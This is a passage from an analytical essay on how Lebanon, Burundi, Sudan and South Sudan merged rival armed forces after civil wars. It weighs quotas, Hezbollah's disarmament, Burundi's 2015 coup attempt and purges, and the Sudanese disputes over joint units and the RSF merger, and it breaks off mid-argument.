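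Gaub warns that these quotas undermine promotion by merit and keep religion at the centre of an institution that is supposed to rise above it. The officer quota was meant to limit Christian dominance but now helps Christians, because each group gets the same number of places at the military academy, while about 300 Christians apply each year compared with 2,000 to 3,000 Muslims.

In March 1991 the cabinet decided that any former militiaman could enlist, but the army took in only 3,000 to 4,000 people from all the militias together, most of them from Amal and the Druze party. The Lebanese Forces, the largest Christian militia, put forward 8,600 soldiers and 100 officers by Gaub's count, or 20,000 names according to an officer interviewed by the Arab Reform Initiative. The army rejected nearly everyone from this militia, which had fought it late in the war, and treated the few it accepted so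 badly that they left.

Former militiamen therefore made up at most a tenth of the army, which had 40,000 troops in 1994 according to the Civil Society Knowledge Centre's *Lebanese Armed Forces (LAF)*. They also entered mostly at the lowest ranks. Krebs and Licklider's eleven-country project, for which Gaub wrote the Lebanese case study, rates the country's military integration as substantial. That rating fits how Lebanon reunited its divided army better than how the army treated the militias.

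### Syrian troops and Hezbollah's exemption

Syria sent troops into Lebanon in 1976 and kept them there until 2005. Its army was supposed to help the Lebanese army extend the government's authority over the whole country. Syria was a strong but biased guarantor, and the disarmament of the militias favoured its allies. Fearon and Laitin class the outcome of 1991 as foreign suppression because the peace redistributed benefits to Syria's Lebanese clients and the former enemies did not hold the real power. This is compatible with Krebs and Licklider's rating, because an army can be well mixed while a foreign power decides what it may do.

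Taif required all the militias to disarm, and the collection of heavy weapons began in April 1991. The Lebanese Forces instead shipped weapons to Africa and Yugoslavia, and the Druze party returned its arsenal to Syria. Hezbollah was the only militia that did not disband. In 1992, under Syrian influence, the government adopted a policy that politicians summed up as "the army, the people, the resistance". It gave the army responsibility for order inside Lebanon and left Hezbollah to fight Israel's occupation of the south.

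This exemption left Hezbollah as the only party that kept its own forces. It also spared the army the task most likely to divide it, since disarming Hezbollah by force would have meant ordering Shia soldiers to fight a Shia movement.

The Syrian withdrawal in 2005 is a rough test of which condition mattered more to the army's unity. The army held together without the Syrian presence, though it may have needed that presence to rebuild. Hezbollah's exemption from disarmament remained in place for another twenty years. Mouawad and Lord (2021) contrast Lebanon with Iraq, whose army fragmented after American troops left, and argue that heavy political interference during rebuilding weakens a mixed army.

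### Staying out of the fight in May 2008

In May 2008, a cabinet that no longer had any Shia ministers made the first serious challenge to that exemption. It ordered officials to dismantle Hezbollah's private telephone network and replace the security chief at Beirut's airport, who was a Hezbollah ally. This Is Beirut (2026), in a commentary critical of Hezbollah, recounts that the army refused to act and warned that enforcing the decisions would break it apart along religious lines. Hezbollah's fighters overran Sunni and Druze districts of the capital, and the government then withdrew its orders.

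Other accounts agree that the army stood aside. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the army did nothing when the fighters seized large parts of Beirut, including the offices of Saad Hariri, a leading Sunni politician. The army's commander, Michel Sleiman, gave American diplomats a further reason on 11 May. According to a leaked embassy cable, republished as Scoop's *Cablegate*, he said that Hezbollah was behaving like a militia but that he did not have enough troops.

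Staying out also caused trouble inside the army, where humiliated officers offered to resign, according to the same cable. But the army did not split, and later that year Sleiman became president as a compromise candidate. Fouad Chehab, the army's first commander, had become president in the same way after refusing to crush an opposition uprising in 1958. Lebanese commanders therefore have a personal reason to stay neutral, in addition to their concern for the army.

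In 2008 Hezbollah used its weapons to make the cabinet reverse a decision, though it did not take over the state. This gave it a veto that the Taif Agreement had not granted. Hezbollah could block the use of the army because the army's commanders expected their soldiers to refuse or desert, whereas the members of Bosnia's presidency block the use of their army through a formal rule.

### Why a united army was hard to use

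The army owes much of its public standing to avoiding some fights. In a survey that Gaub cites, 75 percent of respondents agreed that the Lebanese trust their army, while 42 percent agreed that they trust the state. Agreement about the army was highest among Shia, at 81 percent, and was 65 percent among Maronites. *Situating (In-)Security*, a study of the army's role in a divided country, argues that commanders hold back mainly because others would see any intervention as taking sides, rather than because the army lacks military capability.

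Because the army's units are mixed, no community could easily leave with a whole brigade if the army split today, and the Arab Reform Initiative expects the damage to be more limited than in the civil war. But any unit a commander might send to confront a community also includes members of that community. Estimates of the Shia share of the troops range from about 30 to 40 percent. In a report on what the army would need from 2009 onwards, CSIS, a Washington research institute, warned that any attempt to strengthen the army to fight Hezbollah would fail.

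The army has fought well when the Lebanese were not divided over the enemy. In 2007 it defeated Islamist militants in a Palestinian refugee camp, and Gaub takes the battle as evidence of its cohesion. Her book on the armies of Nigeria, Lebanon and Bosnia rejects the assumption that a mixed army must be weak. The 2007 battle supports her view, but it does not show that the same soldiers would fight a movement with wide support in one of Lebanon's main communities.

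Hezbollah's weapons also limit the army indirectly. Foreign governments fear that anything they give the army could end up with the militia, and *Arming the State Against the Nation* attributes Saudi Arabia's suspension of a $3 billion aid package in 2016 to this fear. The United States has given the army more than $3 billion since 2006 but no heavy artillery. Hezbollah and its allies have also worried that a stronger army would be used against them.

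Keeping the army out of every divisive mission is also risky. The Arab Reform Initiative points out that politicians kept the army out of important decisions in the first months of the civil war, and that frustration among its officers helped to break it up. A commander may not know beforehand whether sending the army to fight or leaving it idle for too long is more likely to break it up.

### The 2025 order to disarm Hezbollah

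In August 2025 Lebanon's government ended the exemption. Hezbollah had suffered heavy losses in a war with Israel the year before, and the ceasefire of November 2024 called for the state to take control of weapons. The new president, Joseph Aoun, a former army commander, had promised the same. The cabinet told the army to draw up a plan, and in September the army's commander, Rodolphe Haykal, presented one with five stages. It would begin south of the Litani River, near the Israeli border, then move north to Beirut and finally cover the whole country.

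The first stage of disarmament went ahead because Hezbollah allowed it. The army destroyed so many weapons south of the Litani that it ran out of explosives, and in January 2026 it declared the stage complete. AP's *Lebanese military moves to new phase of disarming non-state groups like Hezbollah* (2026) reported that Israel called this encouraging but "far from sufficient". The ceasefire text was vague enough that Hezbollah could maintain it applied only south of the river while Israel said it covered all of Lebanon.

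Even in the south, the work was unfinished. The army entered a weapons site at Kfarra in December 2025 but had not cleared it by March, when it suspended work because Israel was threatening to strike. Yeni Şafak's *Lebanese army rejects Israeli claims over Hezbollah disarmament* relays the army's statement that it closed the site on 16 October 2026. Hezbollah had also moved much of its heavy weaponry north of the river, which the first stage did not cover.

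*Israel warns Lebanese army efforts to disarm Hezbollah encouraging but not sufficient* (The National, 2026) cites a senior military official on the difficulty of the second stage of disarmament. He did not expect politicians to force the army into a confrontation, and he thought the government could not give an order that the army was unable to carry out. The second stage was due to start in mid-February and last four months, but Hezbollah's leaders rejected it completely.

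Two weeks later a regional war began with an attack on Iran, Hezbollah's main backer, and fighting with Israel resumed in Lebanon. On 2 March Prime Minister Nawaf Salam declared Hezbollah's military activities illegal and called on the army to act at once. Haykal reportedly argued heatedly with Salam and refused to send his troops to confront Hezbollah directly. Ten days later a newspaper published a statement from unnamed "Patriotic Officers" who opposed any such order. Nobody has established whether serving officers wrote it.

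Lebanon and Israel signed an American-backed framework agreement on 26 June. It requires Lebanon to disarm all armed groups and makes Israel's withdrawal depend on that. The Lebanese army is to move first into two pilot zones, one on each side of the Litani, as Israeli troops leave. Hezbollah and Amal both rejected the deal. On 21 July Israeli forces fired on Lebanese soldiers who were moving into a town in the south, and Israel said the soldiers had entered its security zone.

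The agreement has the commitment problem that Walter describes, since Hezbollah would have to give up its weapons while Israeli troops were still in Lebanon. Foreign troops could help verify disarmament. *Lebanon, Israel agree shortlist of countries that could send troops* (Gebeily, 2026) reported in August that the two governments had agreed on possible contributors, though Israel and the United States had vetoed France. But even if foreign troops confirmed that Hezbollah had disarmed, they would not necessarily protect it or Shia civilians afterwards.

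The news site Lebanon24 reported on 3 November that the framework agreement had brought no progress in four months. On 16 November the American envoy Mike Waltz, visiting Beirut, urged Hezbollah to disarm "voluntarily", according to Arab News' *US ambassador presses Hezbollah to disarm ‘voluntarily’ as Lebanon weighs security* (2026). He and Aoun also discussed what would follow the United Nations peacekeeping force in the south, whose mandate expires on 31 December.

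The army has therefore collected weapons only where Hezbollah accepted this, although the cabinet's instructions were clearer than ever before. This fits the view that a mixed army cannot easily act against one of the communities it draws on, but there are other explanations. Soldiers earn about 30 percent of what they did before the 2019 economic crisis, many have second jobs, and Israel's attacks have led Shia officers to see disarmament as illegitimate. Hezbollah may also be too strong for any Lebanese army to defeat.

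The army was well trained in 1984 and still split, so better pay and equipment may not be enough. But its brigades were then organised by religion, whereas today's units are mixed. Haykal has not ordered them to attack Hezbollah, so nobody knows whether they would obey.

Merging Hezbollah's fighters into the army would avoid that test but would upset the army's religious balance. The Arab Reform Initiative estimates that about 40,000 fighters may need to be demobilised, and the army has slightly fewer than 80,000 members. If a third of the army's current members are Shia and all the fighters joined, Shia would make up more than half of the army. Other communities would then have to trust an army in which Hezbollah's former fighters formed the largest organised group.

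## Burundi: an army with equal ethnic shares

Burundi went further than Lebanon and brought its strongest rebel movement into the national army, under a rule that no ethnic group could make up more than half of its members. For about ten years this army was the best-known success of the country's peace process. In 2015 some of its officers tried to overthrow the president, and his government began to purge the others.

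### Why the army was the central issue

About 85 percent of Burundians are Hutu and most of the rest are Tutsi, but Tutsi officers dominated the state for three decades. According to International Crisis Group's *Insights from the Burundian Crisis (I)*, the three men who governed between 1966 and 1993 all took power in coups, and the army was the main centre of power. In October 1993 soldiers killed Melchior Ndadaye, the first Hutu president, in another coup. *Microdynamics of War-to-Peace Transitions* (Samii 2011) describes how Hutu soldiers then left the army to lead a rebellion against what they called a "mono-ethnic" force. The war that followed had killed about 300,000 people by 2005.

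While Tutsi officers controlled the army, Hutu voters could elect a government but not protect it. Tutsi had reason to fear massacre if they gave up the army. In a talk summarised in the University of Notre Dame's *Barriers to Peace* (2012), the political scientist Kristen Harkness said that rebels would not believe in a settlement unless they could join the army, but that letting them join might drive extremists already in it to violence.

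### The Arusha and Pretoria rules

The Arusha agreement of August 2000 barred any one ethnic group from making up more than 50 percent of the army, with the stated aim of preventing genocide and coups. The agreement let the Senate decide how long the rule would last. Burundi later wrote the cap into its constitution, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Burundi*.

The main Hutu rebel movement, the CNDD-FDD, boycotted Arusha and fought on. Boshoff and Gasana (2003), in *Mapping the Road to Peace in Burundi*, recount how South African mediators brought it to terms with the transitional government in Pretoria in October and November 2003. The *Pretoria Protocol on Political, Defence and Security Power Sharing in Burundi* (2003) added shares for each side to the ethnic shares:

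| Institution | Government side | CNDD-FDD | Ethnic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army general staff and officers | 60% | 40% | Command posts split 50–50 |
| Police general staff | 65% | 35% | 50–50 |
| Intelligence general staff | 65% | 35% | 50–50, with the president making the final choice |

The ethnic quota guaranteed posts to Tutsi in general, whoever they were loyal to, while the 60 percent share guaranteed posts to officers of the old army. If all 40 rebels among every 100 officers were Hutu, ten of the 60 officers from the old army also had to be Hutu to reach ethnic balance.

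Under Arusha only the president could order the army to use force, though he had to consult the authorised bodies and inform parliament. Neither agreement gave the two sides a mutual veto over the use of the army. Unlike in Bosnia, one person decided what the army did, even though the rivals shared its posts. In 2005 Pierre Nkurunziza, who had signed the Pretoria protocol for the rebels, became president, so the side with 40 percent of the officers now had the commander-in-chief.

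### Making one army out of two

An annex to *The Pretoria Protocol on Outstanding Political, Defence and Security Power Sharing Issues*, which the two sides agreed that November, sets out the detailed military terms. The new army kept the old army's system of ranks. Everyone, including the rebels, kept their current rank until a joint sub-commission ruled on each person. An officer needed a degree or experience as an officer, so a rebel commander with little schooling could still qualify. The parties divided posts between holders and deputies, and created the post of deputy chief of staff. "Bridging" courses were to bring the fighters up to a common standard.

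Like most of the countries Licklider examined, Burundi took fighters into its army as individuals. The joint general staff decided how many sergeants and soldiers each side supplied within the ethnic cap. Hutu and Tutsi served in the same barracks.

The merger required large cuts, mostly to the old army. International Crisis Group's *Burundi* (2017) reports that between 2004 and 2008 the country demobilised 41,000 members of the old army and 15,500 former rebels to reach a planned force of 25,000. The process still went smoothly, partly because the soldiers who stayed benefited financially. The government raised their pay in 2006, and from 2007 it sent troops to the African Union's mission in Somalia, where a soldier earned $800 a month, compared with $40 at home. Nearly everyone in the army eventually served a tour there.

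Off duty, the two groups kept apart. Former CNDD-FDD officers avoided the officers' mess in the capital and had their own bars. Officers from the old army called the ex-rebels "bushmen", and the ex-rebels called them little dogs. The old army's officers also resented the fast promotion of men with less education and military experience.

### Samii's study of soldiers in the mixed army

Such anecdotes cannot show whether serving together made soldiers more or less hostile. Many political scientists had expected ethnic quotas to strengthen ethnic identities, since everyone's career would depend on being Hutu or Tutsi. Cyrus Samii, a political scientist at New York University, used the army's retirement rules to test this.

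From late 2005, Burundi retired members of the old army who had reached 45 and let younger ones stay. Soldiers aged 44 and 46 are otherwise much alike, so a sharp difference in attitudes at the cut-off probably comes from staying or leaving. Samii (2013), in *Perils or Promise of Ethnic Integration?*, found no sign that soldiers had lied about their age to stay, which would have produced a cluster just below the limit.

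In the summer of 2007 his team interviewed 1,086 people from the old army, 902 of them Tutsi and 184 Hutu. About two-thirds had joined the mixed force, where they had spent around 18 months. The comparison depends on the much smaller number near the cut-off, with 161 people within five years of it and 265 within ten.

Samii measured prejudice indirectly, because soldiers might hide it if asked about it. He randomly assigned seven Hutu and 17 Tutsi interviewers to the soldiers. He then measured how often soldiers avoided answering 23 sensitive questions, such as which party they had supported in 1993 and what the rebels had been fighting for. The interviewers also noted whether a soldier seemed distracted or reluctant. If soldiers were more evasive with an interviewer from the other ethnic group, Samii treated that as a sign of prejudice.

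Ethnic salience is how much people's ethnic group matters to how they see themselves and their interests. It needed a separate measure, so soldiers said whether they supported their own group's ideas, whether their well-being depended on the group's, and whether what happened to its members mattered to them.

Among retired soldiers within five years of the cut-off, an interviewer from the other ethnic group raised the share of unanswered questions by about 10 percentage points. Service in the mixed army removed about 9 of those points. Among those within ten years of the cut-off, the increase was 9 points, and service removed 8 of them.

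But the estimates are fragile. The five-year result is statistically significant only by a loose standard. In a four-year window, the best width according to a standard formula, the reduction was 4 points, with a margin of error of about 20 points. When Samii also allowed for income and views of the economy, the ten-year result was no longer significant.

Samii found no effect on ethnic salience, and so no sign that the quotas hardened identities. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fairly large change in either direction. In the earlier version of the study, Samii concluded that the evidence "weighs slightly in favor" of quotas.

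Samii compared soldiers in a mixed army with retired soldiers, not with soldiers in an army of one ethnic group. Military training might teach soldiers to hide prejudice even in units that are not mixed, and he could not test for this. Resentment among the retired might also explain some of the gap. Among retired soldiers aged 45 to 50, 56 of the 61 thought they were worse off than those who had stayed, although incomes did not clearly differ at the cut-off.

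The people near the cut-off were also an unusual group. Ninety-three percent were Tutsi, nearly all were sergeants or held similar ranks, and they had served for 24 years on average. The study left out the former rebels, whose leaders now governed the country. Its results therefore suggest that long-serving Tutsi soldiers became somewhat less guarded with Hutu, but they do not show whether generals would resist a president who wanted the army for himself.

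### The coup attempt of May 2015

That test came in April 2015, when Nkurunziza announced that he would run for a third term, which his opponents considered illegal. Police used force against the protests that followed, but the army did not. International Crisis Group describes soldiers stepping between demonstrators and police.

On 13 May, while Nkurunziza was at a summit in Tanzania, Generals Godefroid Niyombare and Cyrille Ndayirukiye tried to depose him. Niyombare was a former chief of staff and a popular figure from the ruling party's rebel days, and Ndayirukiye was a former defence minister from the old army. The attempt failed. Niyombare went into exile, and a court sentenced Ndayirukiye and three other generals to life in prison.

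This coup attempt came more than ten years after the merger, well outside the year of heightened risk that White identified, and it did not divide the army along ethnic lines. Crisis Group suggests that officers from both wartime sides may have plotted together because they had served together for years. If so, integration had built enough trust between former enemies for them to attempt a coup, which they may have seen as a defence of the settlement. Since the agreements gave the president sole authority over the army, officers who objected to how he was using the state could only disobey him or rebel.

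### The purges

The government's first response mainly affected soldiers from the old army. Within weeks, the Taipei Times (2015) reported that most of those arrested were former members of that army, including two colonels. One officer from the old army complained that the authorities were leaving former rebels alone.

The political split came to divide people within each ethnic group, and former rebels did not stay safe for long. In August 2015 attackers killed Adolphe Nshimirimana, a former intelligence chief and one of Nkurunziza's closest allies. Two weeks later others killed Jean Bikomagu, who had been the army's chief of staff during the 1993 coup. More officers died in 2016, among them Emmanuel Buzubona, an ex-rebel colonel whom the intelligence service had suspected of working with opponents of the third term. Burundian officers told Crisis Group that between 600 and 2,000 soldiers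 had deserted, and some formed a new rebel group.

In 2017 the International Federation for Human Rights nevertheless described the campaign as an ethnic purge. It found that hundreds of Tutsi soldiers had been murdered or detained, or had disappeared, according to AP's *Burundi's government purging Tutsi army officers*. The human rights minister, Martin Nyivabandi, rejected the report and said its figures were exaggerated, according to PML Daily's *Burundi purging army on ethnic lines says report* (2017). Crisis Group's account supports parts of both descriptions, since the old army's officers were the first targets but not the only ones.

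### Whether the parity rule slowed the takeover

Burundi's police and intelligence service can be roughly compared with the army, because the government did not apply the quotas to the police and applied them only loosely to intelligence. It filled both with wartime allies, and by 2015 both were largely loyal to it. The army, where the quotas applied, stayed out of the repression that spring, and part of its leadership turned against the president.

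This suggests that the parity rule slowed the ruling party down, probably by keeping many officers who had no obligation to it. But foreign instructors and well-paid work abroad also gave the army's officers interests of their own, and the comparison cannot separate these influences from the effect of the quotas.

Even before 2015, the ruling party got around the rules through a second chain of command inside the army. Its former fighters ran this chain, which led through Nshimirimana to the presidency. Soldiers in this network could ignore their official superiors and still expect promotion. A Tutsi colonel might hold a post the agreements guaranteed while important orders went to someone else.

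After the coup attempt, the government kept the ethnic balance in its senior appointments but chose Tutsi it could rely on, whom one soldier dismissed as "bit players". The defence minister and the chief of staff had previously come from opposite wartime camps. The new minister was a Tutsi, but he was a civilian judge from the ruling party, so his appointment removed the old army's side from the top of the command without breaking any ethnic quota.

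Retirement also reduced the number of Tutsi officers, because the old army's officers were older than the ex-rebels and were not replaced by other Tutsi when they left. At the end of 2016 the government forced another 300 members of the old army, mostly Tutsi, to retire. It had also decided that from 2016 recruits would be 60 percent Hutu and 40 percent Tutsi, which would eventually end even formal parity.

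Outsiders had little power to stop this. The United States and the Netherlands suspended training, and in 2016 the European Union tried to stop routing the pay of Burundi's troops in Somalia through the government. Burundi threatened to withdraw its more than 5,000 troops. In early 2017 the two sides agreed on payment through a commercial bank, which probably still let the government take its share of the pay. The European Union was a poor guarantor in Walter's terms, because punishing Burundi would have damaged a mission that the European Union was funding.

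Krebs and Licklider rated Burundi's merger as substantial, and it was, in both numbers and mixing. Soldiers who had fought each other served together for a decade, at home and in Somalia, and Samii's results modestly support the view that this softened the attitudes of some of them. The army's later history does not contradict that, because Nkurunziza could take over the army without Hutu and Tutsi soldiers hating each other. He needed control of promotions, an intelligence service that could frighten officers, and enough Tutsi willing to serve him, and an ethnic quota limits none of these.

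As the 2020 elections approached, the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation, described Arusha's power-sharing institutions as eroded. Evariste Ndayishimiye won the presidency that year, and Nkurunziza died weeks later. In 2017 Crisis Group had described Ndayishimiye as typical of the hard core of ex-rebel generals loyal to Nkurunziza. In June 2025 the ruling party won all 100 directly elected seats in the National Assembly, so at the start of 2026 it held the presidency, the parliament and command of the army. It is much less clear how many officers from the old army still hold real authority, because an official count of Hutu and Tutsi does not capture purges or informal chains of command.

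## Sudan and South Sudan: shared governments with rival armies

Burundi's president took control of an army that had merged. In Sudan and South Sudan (one country until 2011), former enemies shared governments while many of their soldiers stayed loyal to one side or the other. War returned in 1983, 2013, 2016 and 2023. In 1983 and 2023, the last dispute before the fighting was about merging the forces.

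### The 1972 agreement and the transfers north

In Sudan's first civil war, governments dominated by northerners fought a southern rebel movement called Anya Nya. Shinn (2004), in *Addis Ababa Agreement*, recounts that by late 1971 leaders on both sides thought the war too expensive and did not expect to win it. President Jaafar Nimeiri had also just survived a communist coup attempt and needed allies. The southerners asked for an army that would come under national command only if a foreign power threatened Sudan, but the government refused. In February 1972 the rebels settled for a self-governing southern region and a five-year military arrangement, under which the army in the south would have 12,000 members, half of them southerners and half northerners.

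The two sides disagreed about whether their units could be mixed during those five years. Some southern officers insisted that their units would stay separate until the period ended. The government believed it could start mixing the units as soon as the former rebels had finished retraining, and Shinn considers the government's reading more accurate.

The government broke the one-to-one ratio almost from the start. It retired most of the former rebels and recruited few southerners as officer cadets. The CIA's *Sudan* (1982) confirms that the armed forces limited southern recruitment for security reasons. It also warned in December 1982 that more attacks by southern dissidents might encourage southern troops to mutiny.

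The government's attempts to move former rebels to other posts, often in the north, caused much of the tension. Soldiers at Akobo mutinied in 1975, and some escaped to Ethiopia, where a new rebel movement later formed. In February 1983 the garrisons at Bor and Pibor refused to hand over their weapons before a move north, and in May units of a southern battalion refused to move. John Garang, a lieutenant colonel and former Anya Nya member, went to Bor to mediate and sided with the mutineers. Government troops drove many of the mutineers, still armed, into Ethiopia. By July Garang's new Sudan People's Liberation Army (SPLA) had about 2,500 soldiers there.

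Krebs and Licklider claim that Nimeiri restarted the war by deepening integration, not by refusing it, and this describes the trigger well. The transfers would have spread southern soldiers through the national army, which counts as deeper integration by the usual measures. But for the south this amounted to disarmament, because soldiers scattered among northern garrisons could not defend their region as a battalion stationed there could. Shinn writes that Nimeiri wanted the transfers precisely to neutralise the southern soldiers' power.

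The claim explains the previous ten years less convincingly, because the government had also refused to carry out much of what it had signed. Shinn says a major cause of the war was the failure to properly absorb or demobilise the former rebels, since unemployed fighters were among the main threats to peace. Southern soldiers had also watched the government ignore the ratio, so they had little reason to expect fair treatment in the north.

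The dispute was also political. In June 1983 Nimeiri split the southern region into three. The 1972 agreement required any amendment to win two-thirds of the vote in a southern referendum, but he did not hold one. The South could do little to enforce this veto once the government had broken up the southern army units that might have defended it.

### The 2005 agreement and its joint units

The second war lasted until 2005 and killed an estimated two million people. *Khartoum muscling up on security issues at Naivasha* (2003), a commentary hostile to the government, argues that the 1972 settlement had left the south defenceless and that the SPLA therefore treated security as the essential issue in the new talks. The Comprehensive Peace Agreement of January 2005 let the SPLA keep its own army. The northern army would withdraw from the south and the SPLA from the north, and after six years southerners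 would vote on independence.

The two armies shared only the Joint Integrated Units, which were meant to symbolise national unity and to become the core of a single army if the south voted to stay. *Neither 'joint' nor 'integrated'* (2008), from the Geneva research institute Small Arms Survey, puts their planned strength at 39,600, half from each side. 24,000 were to serve in the south, 3,000 in the capital, Khartoum, and the rest in disputed areas near the border. The units let the northern army keep some troops in the south, close to the oil fields, and let the SPLA keep some in the north, among its wartime supporters.

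Formally, this was close to shared control. The units were under a Joint Defence Board that included both chiefs of staff and had a rotating chair. The chiefs had to agree on the units' commander and deputy, and these posts also alternated between the armies. In practice, each army's half of the units had a second chain of command to its own army. In the southern city of Malakal, the two halves of the local unit lived on opposite sides of town, and their only contact was occasional meetings between senior officers.

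Militias were also a problem in Malakal. The peace agreement required every other armed group to join one of the two armies or a government institution (Small Arms Survey, *Allies and defectors*, 2008). Gabriel Tang-Ginya, a southern militia leader who had fought for the northern government, put his men into the Malakal unit because they feared a transfer to the north. He later told researchers that he still commanded them. According to *Sudan peace accords breaking down?* on the blog CounterVortex, about 150 people died when the two halves of the unit fought each other in November 2006. Jan Pronk, then the UN's envoy, said that the joint units tended to become "a splitting force".

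Tang-Ginya went to Khartoum. When he returned to Malakal in February 2009, the SPLA tried to arrest him, and the unit again split along wartime loyalties. Small Arms Survey's *Conflicting priorities* lists this as one of several bouts of heavy fighting between the two components.

The units had modest successes. Soldiers from both sides patrolled together in a few towns, and 140 of them trained in mine clearance and worked on a railway line. Their pay arrived regularly, which the SPLA's own soldiers could not count on. But by March 2008, seventeen months after the deadline for full deployment, the units were still almost 6,000 troops short and had received no comprehensive joint training.

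This delay gave the SPLA a reason not to withdraw. The northern army had to leave the south by July 2007 whatever happened, whereas the SPLA had to leave the north only once the joint units were in place. The SPLA therefore had a reason to let the units fail, as any party does when its obligation depends on another being met first. In January 2008 UN monitors found that 92 percent of the northern troops had left the south but only 12 percent of the SPLA's had left the north.

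Southerners voted for independence in January 2011, so the joint units never became a national army. The northern half of the Malakal unit included many southerners. When their commanders ordered them north to disarm and take compensation, 784 of them defected to the SPLA with their weapons, according to Small Arms Survey's *Former SAF Joint Integrated Unit displays its weapons* (2011). South Sudan became a separate country that July.

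The agreement therefore failed to build a shared army, but it did lead to the south's referendum. The forces the SPLA kept probably helped more than the joint units did. In 1983 Nimeiri could withdraw the south's autonomy without facing an organised southern army, but in 2011 the government in Khartoum would have had to fight one to stop the vote.

### South Sudan's merged army splits

The southerners also had to make peace among themselves. The Dinka, the south's largest ethnic group, dominated the SPLA, while Nuer commanders led the South Sudan Defence Forces, the militia alliance that Tang-Ginya's men had belonged to. The 2006 Juba agreement brought the alliance's soldiers and officers into the SPLA, according to Good Authority. The southern government in effect bought their loyalty by adding them to an already large payroll. SPLA soldiers were paid more than northern soldiers, though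 often late.

A government can end a war quickly by buying rival commanders into its army, because a commander gains a salary and a rank without first having to trust anyone. But his soldiers may stay loyal to him, and then he can take them out again, as Tang-Ginya's continuing hold over his fighters suggests. The government must also keep paying, and any new militia leader can see that an armed following is worth money.

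In December 2013 a dispute between President Salva Kiir, a Dinka, and his former deputy Riek Machar, a Nuer, split the army. *South Sudan sets Dec. 22 for long-awaited general elections* (Takpiny, 2026) describes fighting between soldiers loyal to each man. By 2018 the war had killed about 400,000 people.

Licklider found that none of the armies in his and Krebs's eleven cases collapsed through violence among its recruits. South Sudan was not one of those cases, and it fits the finding poorly. Krebs and Licklider could reply that the leaders quarrelled first and the soldiers followed. *Civil–Military Relations and Civil War Recurrence* (Berg 2020) gives the army's structure more weight. In Berg's account, restructured forces can restart a war in three ways: they can exclude a faction, which then rebels; officers can use the money and units they control to challenge the government; or harsh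 repression can turn a small rebellion into a large one.

Berg's cross-national data show a lower risk of war where officers come from varied backgrounds and civilians have real oversight of the army. He also finds that civil wars that restarted between 1960 and 2012 did so after 4.5 years on average. By then the former enemies were competing over the army's budgets and appointments rather than deciding whether to join it. South Sudan's army split seven years after the Juba agreement, so its early survival was poor evidence that the merger had worked.

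A peace agreement in August 2015 put Kiir and Machar back into one government. It also brought some of Machar's soldiers to Juba, the capital, where the first platoon arrived on a UN plane in spring 2016. The soldiers gave Machar some protection in a city that Kiir's army controlled, but their arrival also put two hostile forces within a short drive of each other. Machar's force was probably too small to deter a battle, though it was large enough to turn a clash into one. The two sides fought in Juba in July 2016, Machar fled, and the war resumed.

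### The unfinished army of the 2018 agreement

Kiir and Machar signed another agreement in 2018 and formed a unity government in 2020, with Machar as first vice president. They promised to train and deploy a unified national force. Eight years after the agreement, they had still not fully deployed it, according to allAfrica's *A Shrinking UNMISS Must Pre-Empt South Sudan's Electoral Violence* (2026). The article cites an estimate by Christian Aid and its partners that the parties had carried out 37 percent of the agreement by July 2026.

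Kiir used the delay to push Machar out. In March 2025, after a mostly Nuer militia attacked an army base at Nasir, the government placed Machar under house arrest. He is on trial for treason, murder and crimes against humanity, and he denies the charges. allAfrica's *Credible Elections Are No Longer Possible in South Sudan* describes how Kiir then removed Machar's followers from the government and gave their posts to a splinter faction allied with himself. A guaranteed share of posts protects a party only if that party chooses who fills them. In Burundi, Nkurunziza had similarly filled Tutsi posts with Tutsi he could rely on.

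Power-sharing formally ended on 22 September 2026, when Kiir dissolved the unity government and appointed a caretaker administration. allAfrica's *Kiir Dissolves Government Ahead of December 22 Elections* reports that he had just signed changes to the electoral law that dropped the requirements for a census and a permanent constitution before a vote. He dismissed all the vice presidents but stays in office with full powers until a new president takes over.

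South Sudan's deputy UN ambassador defended the election as a necessary part of peace and said the country should stop postponing it. Murithi Mutiga of International Crisis Group warned that a rushed vote could be "a final blow" to the 2018 agreement (Machol and Lederer, 2026, *South Sudan’s Elections Next Month Risk Unraveling a Fragile Peace, Envoys Warn*). On 14 November the election commission moved the vote from 22 December to 11 February 2027 without giving a reason (ABC News, 2026, *South Sudan postpones first national elections again, to February 2027*).

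Fighting had already spread. ACLED, which tracks political violence, recorded 3,250 deaths between 1 January and 22 November 2026. Some resulted from local feuds, but The New Arab's *South Sudan postpones first national elections until February* also describes escalating clashes between Kiir's forces and Machar's followers.

Outsiders have pressed for Machar's release without success. The UN mission had 12,234 personnel in June 2026, against an authorised 21,949, and the Security Council had cut the mission's troop limit that April. The mission has a mandate to protect civilians and support the agreement, but it is too weak to act as a guarantor.

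### Sudan's two armies and the deadline of April 2023

In Sudan, the regular army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) shared power after protesters helped bring down the dictator Omar al-Bashir in 2019. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan commanded the army and headed the ruling council. His deputy was the RSF's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. The generals governed with civilians until they seized full control in a coup in October 2021. The RSF had up to 100,000 fighters by some estimates, according to Dawn's *Sudanese factions tackle forming single army in transition talks*. Like Hezbollah, the RSF kept its own forces while sharing in government, but Sudan's army was prepared to fight it.

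In December 2022 the generals and the main pro-democracy alliance signed a Framework Agreement to return Sudan to civilian rule. It called for the RSF to join the army but left the details for later. The army wanted to complete the merger in two years, while the RSF wanted ten, a civilian negotiator told Africanews (2023).

The army and the RSF also disagreed about who would run the merger. The army wanted the RSF under its own control. By April the argument had narrowed to "command and control" of the committee that would oversee the merger, according to Africanews' *Sudan fails to meet deadline to form civilian govt* (2023). This mattered as much as how many years the merger would take, because whoever ran the committee could presumably influence which RSF officers kept their posts and where and how quickly their units moved.

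The parties planned to sign a final deal on 1 April and name a civilian government on 11 April, which made the dispute over the merger urgent. On 29 March the army walked out of the closing session of a workshop on security reform. The next day the RSF declared its commitment to a single army (Sudan Tribune, *RSF declare firm commitment to the formation of single army in Sudan*, 2023). The army's spokesman replied that the army would sign nothing without a clear schedule for the merger. "We cannot have two armies in the country," he said (Sudan Tribune, *No agreement without clear schedules for RSF integration*, 2023). The parties missed the signing on 1 April and again on 6 April. They had still not named a government by 11 April, and war broke out on 15 April.

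### Why a merger deadline can start a war

A deadline for merging two armies sets a date after which one side will be weaker. If that side doubts the promises it has received, its best time to fight is before the deadline. This is a commitment problem in which both sides know in advance when power will shift. A simple example with invented numbers shows why the two sides could disagree so sharply about whether the merger should take two years or ten.

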